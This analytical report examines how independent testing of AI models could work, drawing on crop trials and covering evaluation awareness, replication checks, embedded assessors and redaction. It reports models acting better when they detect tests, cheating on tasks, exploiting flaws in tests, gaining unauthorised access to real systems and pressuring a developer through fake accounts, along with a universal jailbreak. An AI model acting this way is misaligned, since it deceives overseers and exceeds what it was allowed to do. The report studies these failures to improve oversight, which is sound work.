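Developers sometimes delay or restrict a model despite pressure to release it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and at first offered the model's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. It also gave GPT-5.6 to a limited set of partners while it continued testing before a wider release.

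The precautions took substantial computing power and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

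The pause came after a real break-in, so it is weaker evidence that test results alone can stop a developer. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it also says that it paused training after that incident, and it describes the early signs of Astra's hacking ability as a separate development. The break-in also happened during testing, before the question of release had come up. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued in a comment quoted by Axios that release is no longer the important barrier, because a badly behaved model can do harm during training or internal tests.

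OpenAI's framework has a rule for this earlier stage. If OpenAI breached the framework in Astra's case, this is the rule it most likely broke. If a model reaches Critical hacking ability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It stopped the internal activities that did not meet its new security requirements and let others continue. On 18 August, it was still doing smaller-scale training, while a significant amount of other work waited to move to more secure systems.

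The wording of the rule arguably supports three readings. On a strict reading, a model that might be Critical should have triggered a full halt until OpenAI had finished its new standards. On a lenient reading, the rule did not apply until OpenAI confirmed the rating around 1 September, and by then it had the safeguards. On a third, OpenAI met the condition on 7 August by announcing stricter controls, so only work outside those controls had to stop. The people who had to choose among these readings had their own training runs waiting on the decision.

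## How far are crop trials a guide to testing AI models?

Crop trials have settled rules for many of the choices that AI developers still make for themselves, such as where to test, what to compare the product with and which sample should count. These rules transfer well to tests of how useful a model is. They need bigger changes for tests of how dangerous it is, mainly because a model may recognise that it is being tested and because the failures that matter most are rare.

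| In a crop trial | In an AI test | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Tasks, prompts and tools | Closely for average performance, loosely for risk |
| Season | Users and tools that appear after release | Loosely |
| Check variety | Previous model, tested in the same way | Closely for usefulness, badly for danger |
| Target environment | Intended use | Closely for customers, loosely for attackers |
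| Authenticated seed sample | Exact model version, with its safeguards and settings | Closely |

### Sites and seasons

A wheat's yield depends partly on the field, and a model's score depends partly on its "harness", the software that gives it tools and keeps track of its work. The score also depends on how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) the model is allowed to use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising.

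Testing a model a thousand times with one weak harness is like growing a crop variety in thirty plots in one field. Both give a precise score for those conditions but little information about any others. Using several harnesses and sets of tasks, like planting at ten sites, helps show how much the results depend on the conditions.

Crop trials are a weaker guide to testing for dangerous abilities, because a farmer cares about the average over many fields, while an attacker will use whichever set-up works best. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), suggests using averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk.

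AI testing has no good equivalent of the growing season. A wheat trial has to wait until next year for another season, whereas an AI tester can run thousands of tasks in an afternoon and repeat them the next day. The closest thing to a new season is the arrival of users and tools that the tester did not foresee, and running the same test for longer before release would not cover them.

### The previous model as a check variety

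Testers can compare a new model with an old one fairly if both get the same tasks, tools and budget. The evaluation organisation METR does this when it estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can be, in human working time, for the model to complete it with a given reliability. When METR changed its tasks and software, it retested models on the new set-up. British trial growers likewise plant the check varieties again each year instead of relying on old yields.

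Comparing each new AI model with the last one can weaken the standard for dangerous abilities over time. A new wheat has to improve on listed varieties, so the standard rises as those varieties get better. But if a developer accepts each model because it is only 5% more dangerous than the last, ten releases allow a total rise of 63%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 relies partly on a comparison of this kind. It reports that the model "differed only modestly" from the earlier Mythos 5.1 in tests related to chemical and biological weapons. Opus 5.5 had not overcome several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher of two capability thresholds. But Anthropic also uses an absolute standard, because that threshold is defined as the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

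The threshold is vague, however. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic's next model also fell short of the threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed it. Crop officials replace old check varieties as better ones appear. A developer tracking danger should also keep an old model as a permanent check, so that it can see when many small increases have added up to a large one.

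### Intended use and the exact version

ICAR counted only southern sites for its rice because it had bred the rice for the south. An AI developer testing usefulness can reasonably do something similar by leaving out tasks its customers will never attempt. But attackers ignore the intended use, so a developer that sold a model for office work and skipped the hacking tests would be leaving out the uses where the harm would occur.

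The seed sample has a closer equivalent in AI testing. British officials can check a variety's identity using seed that trial organisers keep back. A developer has a better check, because a digital fingerprint of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) identifies them exactly.

But customers get more than the weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Mythos has the looser safeguards and is only for approved organisations, while anyone can use Fable.

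Safeguards can change performance even on harmless work. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after an export ban, users thought it had become less capable. The software blogger paddo reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that the weights were the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 later scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a programming benchmark because of its hacking safeguards, although the tasks did not involve hacking.

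Anthropic ran some of its tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get. That is a good way to learn what happens if the safeguards fail, but it does not test the product on sale. A test report therefore needs to state which weights, safeguards, tools and settings were used. The International Network would also have it name the company hosting the model, since the same model can have materially different abilities on different providers' systems.

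### When a model recognises the test

Wheat grows the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Researchers call the ability to detect tests "evaluation awareness".

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Their measure, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

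These scores come from asking the models directly, so they don't show how often a model would consider the question unprompted. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied.

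Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when the models mentioned being in a test. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by suggesting that high scores might block its release. According to OpenAI, the model showed clear signs of recognising a test in 52% of these samples, against 0% in the comparison samples, but it still answered correctly.

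A small experiment on a newer model had a more worrying result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and sometimes added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

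peralice calls the work tentative, and it took only a couple of days. If the result holds up, it also undermines the use of an older model as a check. Without the extra line, Fable 5.2 cheated 23 percentage points less often than Fable 5.1. With it, the gap was 46 points, so the apparent improvement doubled. Bad weather that hurts the candidate and the check equally drops out of the comparison, but a cue that affects mainly the newer model does not.

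Anthropic's own figures do not show how large the problem is. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The share was 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether these choices made the model look better or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

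The error can also go the other way, with a model behaving worse because it thinks nothing is real. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

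Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training could explain the improvement, but so could models getting better at recognizing tests. The reason matters for release decisions because the improvement would carry over to real use only if it came from better training.

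Testers look for clues in a model's actions and written reasoning, but these clues are becoming less reliable. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from such evidence. In December 2026, AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

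These differences change how independent testing should be done more than they weaken the case for it. A model can recognise an outsider's test as easily as its developer's, so having another organisation run the same test won't solve the problem. India's rice trials use codes to hide each variety's identity from the people growing it, but AI testers have to disguise the test itself so that the model doesn't recognise it, which requires tasks that closely resemble real use.

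Testers may also need access to the model's internal workings. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Independence still helps when none of these methods is good enough. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. A company with a launch date would find that decision harder to make.

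### Average yields and rare disasters

Testers can ignore a few odd plants in a wheat trial because they barely change the average yield. But the result of an AI safety test may depend on one run in a hundred thousand.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error left the models online. Anthropic found three of the incidents among about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

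These incidents are hard to turn into a failure rate. Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. The second figure is misleading because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models had little chance to fail in this way. The rate that matters is how often a model fails when it has the opportunity, which an average over all its work doesn't measure.

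A few severe cases can also outweigh many good scores. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in hacking tests.

Unlike grain weights in a crop trial, AI test results may need someone to read the individual runs, even when the final figure is an ordinary average. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those runs.

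The need to find rare failures strengthens the case for independent testing. A few hundred clean runs cannot rule out a rare failure, so testers have to search for the conditions that cause it. A developer hoping to launch has little reason to prolong a search that has found nothing. The best precedent from crop testing is the disease trial, in which testers infect the plants on purpose, rather than the yield trial.

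### Ten weeks between versions

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November. At that pace, it would release about ten newer versions before a two-year trial of Fable 5.1 finished. A wheat breeder can accept two years of trials more easily because an approved variety can stay on the list for ten years or more.

Speed therefore weakens the case for copying the length of crop trials, but it is a poor argument against outside testing. AI testers don't have to wait for a harvest, and SecureBio found a serious fault in GPT-6.2 Astra within four days. Testers are limited mainly by how much skilled staff, computing power and model access they have. Money and advance planning can increase all three.

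Changes after approval are harder to deal with. A listed wheat variety must stay true to its description, but there is no such requirement for a hosted model, which customers use on the developer's or another company's computers. Its owner can change the safeguards or settings overnight without changing the name, so a test result may describe a version that is no longer sold.

Outside testers would need to repeat their most important tests after each substantial change to a model, using tasks and access they had arranged beforehand. A set of tests they can run in days would be more useful than one long trial. It should include some new tasks each time, since a developer could otherwise train the model to do well on the old ones.

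### Taking a product back

If an approved crop variety turns out badly, officials can withdraw it. Some farmers may already have sown the seed, but sales stop and the variety gradually disappears.

A hosted model is easier to withdraw than a wheat variety, because the company running it can switch it off for everyone at once or replace it with an older version. This makes it reasonable to release the model in stages and keep testing it, if someone is watching for trouble and is willing to act. But switching it off won't undo a break-in or retrieve information the model has already given to someone planning an attack.

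Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. These developers can delete their own copy but not the downloaded ones, and users can keep running the model or train it further so that it stops refusing requests. People may learn of a fault from later tests, but no one can withdraw the model.

This strengthens the case for independent testing before publication. The testers should also try the model without safeguards and with further training, because users will be able to do both. The developer loses some sales or attention if publication is delayed by a few weeks, but a mistake could be permanent.

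### Are drugs or aircraft a better comparison?

Drug and aircraft approval are better guides to testing AI models than wheat variety approval in two respects. Regulators in both fields look for rare and severe harm, and the companies they oversee have far more money at stake than most plant breeders.

Crop trials are a more useful guide on who does the testing. Drug companies usually organise the clinical trials of their own products, and aircraft makers' employees carry out some safety checks on the regulator's behalf. British wheat trials spread the work among rival breeders and outside bodies, and compare all the candidates under the same rules.

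Neither drug trials nor aircraft safety analysis solves the problem of a model that can detect tests. Patients know they are in a drug trial, but researchers can give one group a dummy pill so that both groups have similar expectations. An older AI model can't serve as the same kind of control if the newer one is better at detecting tests. Aircraft engineers can estimate the chance of a disaster partly from the known failure rates of individual parts, but nobody can yet do this for a large AI model.

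## What can third-party replication catch?

Strictly, third-party replication means that an outside body repeats a developer's test to see whether it gets the same result. People also use the term loosely for three other checks: recalculating a result from the developer's data, testing the same claim in a new way, and reviewing the argument that leads from the results to a decision. Each of the four catches different errors, so a safety claim can pass one check and fail another.

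| Check | What the outsider does | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Repeats the test with the same tasks, model and settings | Faulty software, lucky runs, undisclosed settings | A test that is too weak or measures the wrong thing |
| Re-analysis | Recalculates the result from the developer's data | Miscounting, selective reporting, flattering summaries | Data the developer never collected or handed over |
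| New test | Tests the same claim with different tasks or methods | Weak elicitation, a convenient choice of tasks | Anything that takes more skill or time than the outsider has |
| Review of reasoning | Reads the evidence and the argument built on it | Conclusions that go beyond the evidence, overlooked dangers | Errors in results the reviewer has to take on trust |

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, covers all of these except re-analysis in its report on outside assessments. The report also includes "supplementation", in which a developer brings in outsiders because it lacks staff or specialist knowledge. Supplementation may improve the test, but it adds to the developer's own testing rather than checking it.

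### Two scores for o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When o3 went on sale in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

Luck is a poor explanation for the gap. OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch used 290. If both sets were random samples of equally hard problems, the standard error of the difference would be:

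√(0.25 × 0.75/180 + 0.10 × 0.90/290) ≈ 0.037

That is 3.7 percentage points, and the scores were about 15 points apart.

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have got a higher score because it used a more powerful harness, gave the model more computing power, or tested it on a different set of problems. The difference in problems alone probably can't explain the gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. Even if Epoch's set included all 180 of OpenAI's problems, and every correct answer came from those, o3 would have scored only 16% on them.

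The model had changed as well. OpenAI's staff said they had tuned the version on sale for speed and everyday use. ARC Prize, which runs another benchmark, confirmed that this was not the model it had tested in December. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score, close to Epoch's, so the company had not invented anything, but it had put its best figure in the headline.

Epoch's test was therefore not a true rerun, and its result could not show which of these differences mattered most. Epoch would have needed the December model and OpenAI's settings to find out. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that outsiders often struggle to get a near-identical model and full records of the original test, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. Even with both, the scores may differ a little, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

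Epoch was not fully independent of OpenAI either, which had paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and answers.

### Recalculating from the developer's data

A comparable disagreement in 2026 involved one developer's figures and no new test. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a great deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, which METR read, where Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

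METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic had described the speed-up as "less than two", and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording was literally true, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. Rerunning Anthropic's tests would not have caught this, because the problem was in how Anthropic summarised the numbers.

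Earlier in the year, METR (2026) found a plainer mistake in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, which made each answer matter more, and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

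Sometimes a developer finds an error while preparing data for an outsider. When Anthropic first searched for break-ins that had occurred during its hacking tests, it found only three of the four because the AI agent looking for relevant transcripts missed a set of them. The company noticed this in August 2026 while assembling transcripts for METR, before METR had analysed any of them. The missing set contained the fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

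### Testing the same claim in a new way

Rerunning a weak test won't reveal what it missed. If a developer used poor prompts to test a model for hacking skills, an outsider who copies those prompts will get the same low score. Only a new test with better elicitation is likely to find the ability that the first test missed.

Britain's AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards with a set of malicious hacking requests supplied by OpenAI. AISI's experts found a "universal jailbreak", a single method of attack that produced forbidden answers across the whole set. They then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build a harness that applied the method automatically and kept it working through long exchanges. If they had only sent OpenAI's requests to the model again, they would probably have found that the safeguards worked.

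The reliability of a new test depends on the skill of the people who run it. With o3, the outsider's lower score was probably the better guide for ordinary customers. On a test of dangerous ability, the developer's higher score would be the better guide. If a developer gets 25% and an outsider with a weaker harness gets 10%, the outsider's score makes the model look safer than it is.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators. It accepts a shared harness for comparing two models, but to find out what one model could do, it recommends the strongest set-up a capable user could reasonably build. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator should report it as a lower bound. OpenAI also shares its advice on elicitation and asks outsiders testing a model's abilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex. That should prevent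 some very weak tests, although outsiders who depend on OpenAI's advice may miss whatever OpenAI has missed.

METR ran into a different problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR didn't have enough hard tasks left to find that limit. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information to be confident.

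For Mythos 5.1 three months later, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic staff member (METR, 2026). It also ran a small number of its own tests. That may have been the best use of ten working days with the model, but it made the exercise less of a new test and more of a review of Anthropic's evidence. If models keep outgrowing the tests that outsiders have ready, outside checks will increasingly depend on the developer's own figures.

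### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case

The fullest public example of an outsider reviewing a developer's reasoning dates from October 2026. Anthropic had argued in its August risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument had eight main claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to exist unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. The report also included a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review was hardly independent.

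Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They started before Anthropic announced staff-like access for METR and did not get that access.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious reservation, because a method that would give a low result even if the risk were high provides little evidence about the risk.

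METR read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer who had only the public report could not have discovered this.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. An unused veto can still make reviewers cautious, but METR published criticism strong enough to suggest that it didn't hold back much.

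The review came too late to affect the release of the models it covered. METR published it on 20 October, about three months after the date of Anthropic's risk estimate, and Mythos 5.1 had been out since 1 September. Its reassurance will probably also become outdated quickly. If the risk is low mainly because a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, someone has to make that judgment again for each more capable model.

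### Who chooses the testers, and what they may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give an outside team continuing, employee-like access, and compared this to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An outsider who works inside a company on these terms is called an embedded assessor.

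Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's work, but Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

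A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave; and Goodfire, which studies their inner workings. Each group works within an agreed scope, under a protocol that covers disputes, conflicts of interest and "cool off" periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

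| Arrangement | Access | The developer's power over publication | Tied to a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5.1 | The model for ten working days, plus information from Anthropic | Anthropic could review and edit the text | Yes, before it |
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Veto and redaction | No, published afterwards |
| METR inside Anthropic | Employee-like | Redaction, but no veto | No, continuing |
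| Apollo and Transluce inside OpenAI | On site, within an agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay | No, four months and six weeks |

In every row, the developer chose the outsider. Only the first arrangement was designed to produce a finding before a particular model came out. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a four-month pilot could easily begin before one release and finish after the next. Its findings might improve later models, but they will come too late for some launches.

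Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, though he approves of the four choices and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. OpenAI said the pilot met a different commitment, AI companies' pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

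Within three weeks there was a public disagreement over access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Without that right, readers of its final report might have taken "we found no problem" to mean that Apollo had been able to examine everything.

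### What redaction does to a finding

METR has a similar right at Anthropic and used it on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that might speed up other AI developers.

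Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, since details of how to speed up AI research could help rivals and worsen the danger METR was studying. But readers can check very little for themselves. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Because the evidence is so ambiguous, other experts might reach a different conclusion from METR's if they could see it.

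The same day, METR published a companion piece on Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers have to take both judgments largely on trust.

Redaction had mattered less in a broader exercise early in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions that METR noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR may have seen less sensitive material that time. Deeper access gives outsiders more to examine, but it also gives the developer more reasons to keep the outsiders' evidence private.

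According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A finding that six people reached using confidential files is hard for anyone else to repeat.

### Are the checkers independent?

Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR tested Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, so it didn't risk losing a fee if Anthropic disliked the result. But it did risk losing access to unreleased models, and it can't do much to evaluate them without that access.

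In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR could not meet the standard for accountants, who would normally have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

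The argument about authority is the strongest. A bank can't remove its government supervisors, while Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, though this would do some harm to its reputation. The argument about social ties is harder to assess. METR has published three reviews of risk claims that Anthropic made in 2026. It criticised the evidence or the threshold judgment in each, sometimes harshly, which one wouldn't expect from a compliant auditor. But it accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion of low or very low risk all three times. Anthropic may well have been right each time, so the reviews don't show how METR would behave if it thought the conclusion itself was wrong.

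Taxpayers fund government institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so they don't depend on developers for income. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, but the agreements were voluntary. A government may also want its own country's AI companies to win, and could press its institute not to hold them back.

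### The arithmetic of spot checks

Outsiders can't rerun every test on every model, but they may not need to if the threat of a check keeps developers honest. Suppose a developer gains G by tilting a test, perhaps through an earlier launch. An outsider checks that test with probability *p*, and a check detects the tilt with probability *d*. If the outsider finds it, the developer loses L. On average, tilting the test is worth:

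G − p·d·L

A developer does better by testing honestly when p·d·L is greater than G. If *p* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.5, a tilted test has a one in 20 chance of discovery, so L has to be more than 20 times G. If launching early is worth $50 million, discovery would have to cost the developer over $1 billion. China tries to make L large with three-year trial bans for seed companies that seriously break the rules.

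The alternative is to raise *p* or *d*. The table shows how far different kinds of extra effort would reduce the penalty needed.

| Plan | p | d | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team checks one test in ten | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 G |
| Two teams separately check the same test | 0.1 | 0.75 | 13 G |
| Two teams check different tests | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 G |
| One team makes 50 attempts at the task | 0.1 | 0.24 | 42 G |
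| One team makes 500 attempts at the task | 0.1 | 0.96 | 10 G |

A second team does more to deter cheating if it checks a different test, because two teams on the same test will often find the same thing. In the last two rows, a developer leaves out some successful runs and reports that a model succeeds at a harmful task 2% of the time, when the true rate is 5%. The outsider raises an alarm only if the number of successes would be very unlikely at a true rate of 2%, which keeps false alarms below 3%. With 50 attempts, an alarm requires at least four successes, and the outsider will miss the underreporting about three times in four. With 500 attempts, it requires at least 17, and the outsider will nearly always catch the underreporting. Capping how much testers can use a model therefore weakens both the test and the deterrent.

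False alarms matter too. If a check wrongly accuses an honest developer with probability *f*, honesty costs that developer p·f·L on average, and the condition becomes:

p·(d − f)·L > G

If *p* and *d* are still 0.1 and 0.5, and *f* is 0.1, L has to exceed 25 times G. The o3 case suggests that scores often differ without any cheating, so an outsider can't treat every gap as evidence of it. Finding the cause takes time and usually the developer's help.

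The formula also assumes that the developer doesn't know which tests the outsider will check. Agreeing on a scope tells the developer much of this. OpenAI knows that Transluce is reviewing its alignment tests and that Apollo is looking for models that undermine their controls, so neither pilot gives it a reason to be more careful with a biology test. Other outsiders may still check that test, but OpenAI will often know about them in advance too, because they need its permission to test an unreleased model.

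The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating reruns on results that are surprising, important to safety or close to a threshold. This is a good way to find honest mistakes where they would do the most damage. But a developer could avoid scrutiny by skewing a result until it was comfortably below the threshold. Choosing some of the reruns at random would help deter this.

Redaction can weaken the deterrent even after an outsider has found a problem. If the developer can keep half of all damaging findings out of the published report, and its only loss comes from publicity, the loss L needed to deter cheating doubles from 20 to 40 times G.

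Penalties can't prevent mistakes the developer doesn't know it is making, such as Anthropic's accidental miscounting of a survey answer. For such errors, only the chance of finding them matters. If one test in 20 is checked, errors in the other 19 get through, which is a good reason to check every test that a release depends on and save random checks for the rest.

### Too few people, too little time

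The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. A good rerun of a biology test needs people who understand both AI systems and biology and can keep secrets. A full set of reruns also takes a lot of time and computing power. The Forum advises involving outsiders at the times and to the depth most likely to produce "meaningful test signals", and describes their work as an addition to internal testing. This advice is sensible, but it lets each developer decide when outside testing is worthwhile.

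Because evaluators are scarce, some already work with more than one developer. METR works inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors, and SecureBio tests models for both companies. This overlap makes it easier to compare the two developers, but a weakness in METR's methods could affect the checks on both. The shortage also makes it hard for a developer to replace an evaluator after a disagreement, which gives the few good evaluators some bargaining power.

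Outsiders can write hard tasks, build harnesses and practise on older models months before a new one arrives. METR would have needed this preparation to find the limits of Mythos 5. Raising money for it is difficult if funding comes one model at a time.

AI developers could pay for outside checks without choosing the tester, as breeders do in British wheat trials. Developers would pay a fixed fee for each major model, and someone else would assign the testers. Testers would then have no particular client to please, and could spend part of the money preparing for unannounced models.

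## What would fixing the test protocol in advance achieve?

An outsider who reruns a developer's test with the same settings will probably get a similar score, even if the developer tried twenty other settings first and kept the best. Preregistration is meant to catch this kind of selection. The developer writes a dated plan setting out the test, the analysis and the pass rule before seeing any results, so that readers can compare the finished report with it.

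AI researchers can try many versions of an experiment and report only the results that suit them, because each version takes seconds to run and costs very little. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to lean towards a number one has just seen. The versions differed in the model, the prompt, the question and the handling of odd answers. Some showed strong anchoring, some none and some the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and published their results as consistent evidence.

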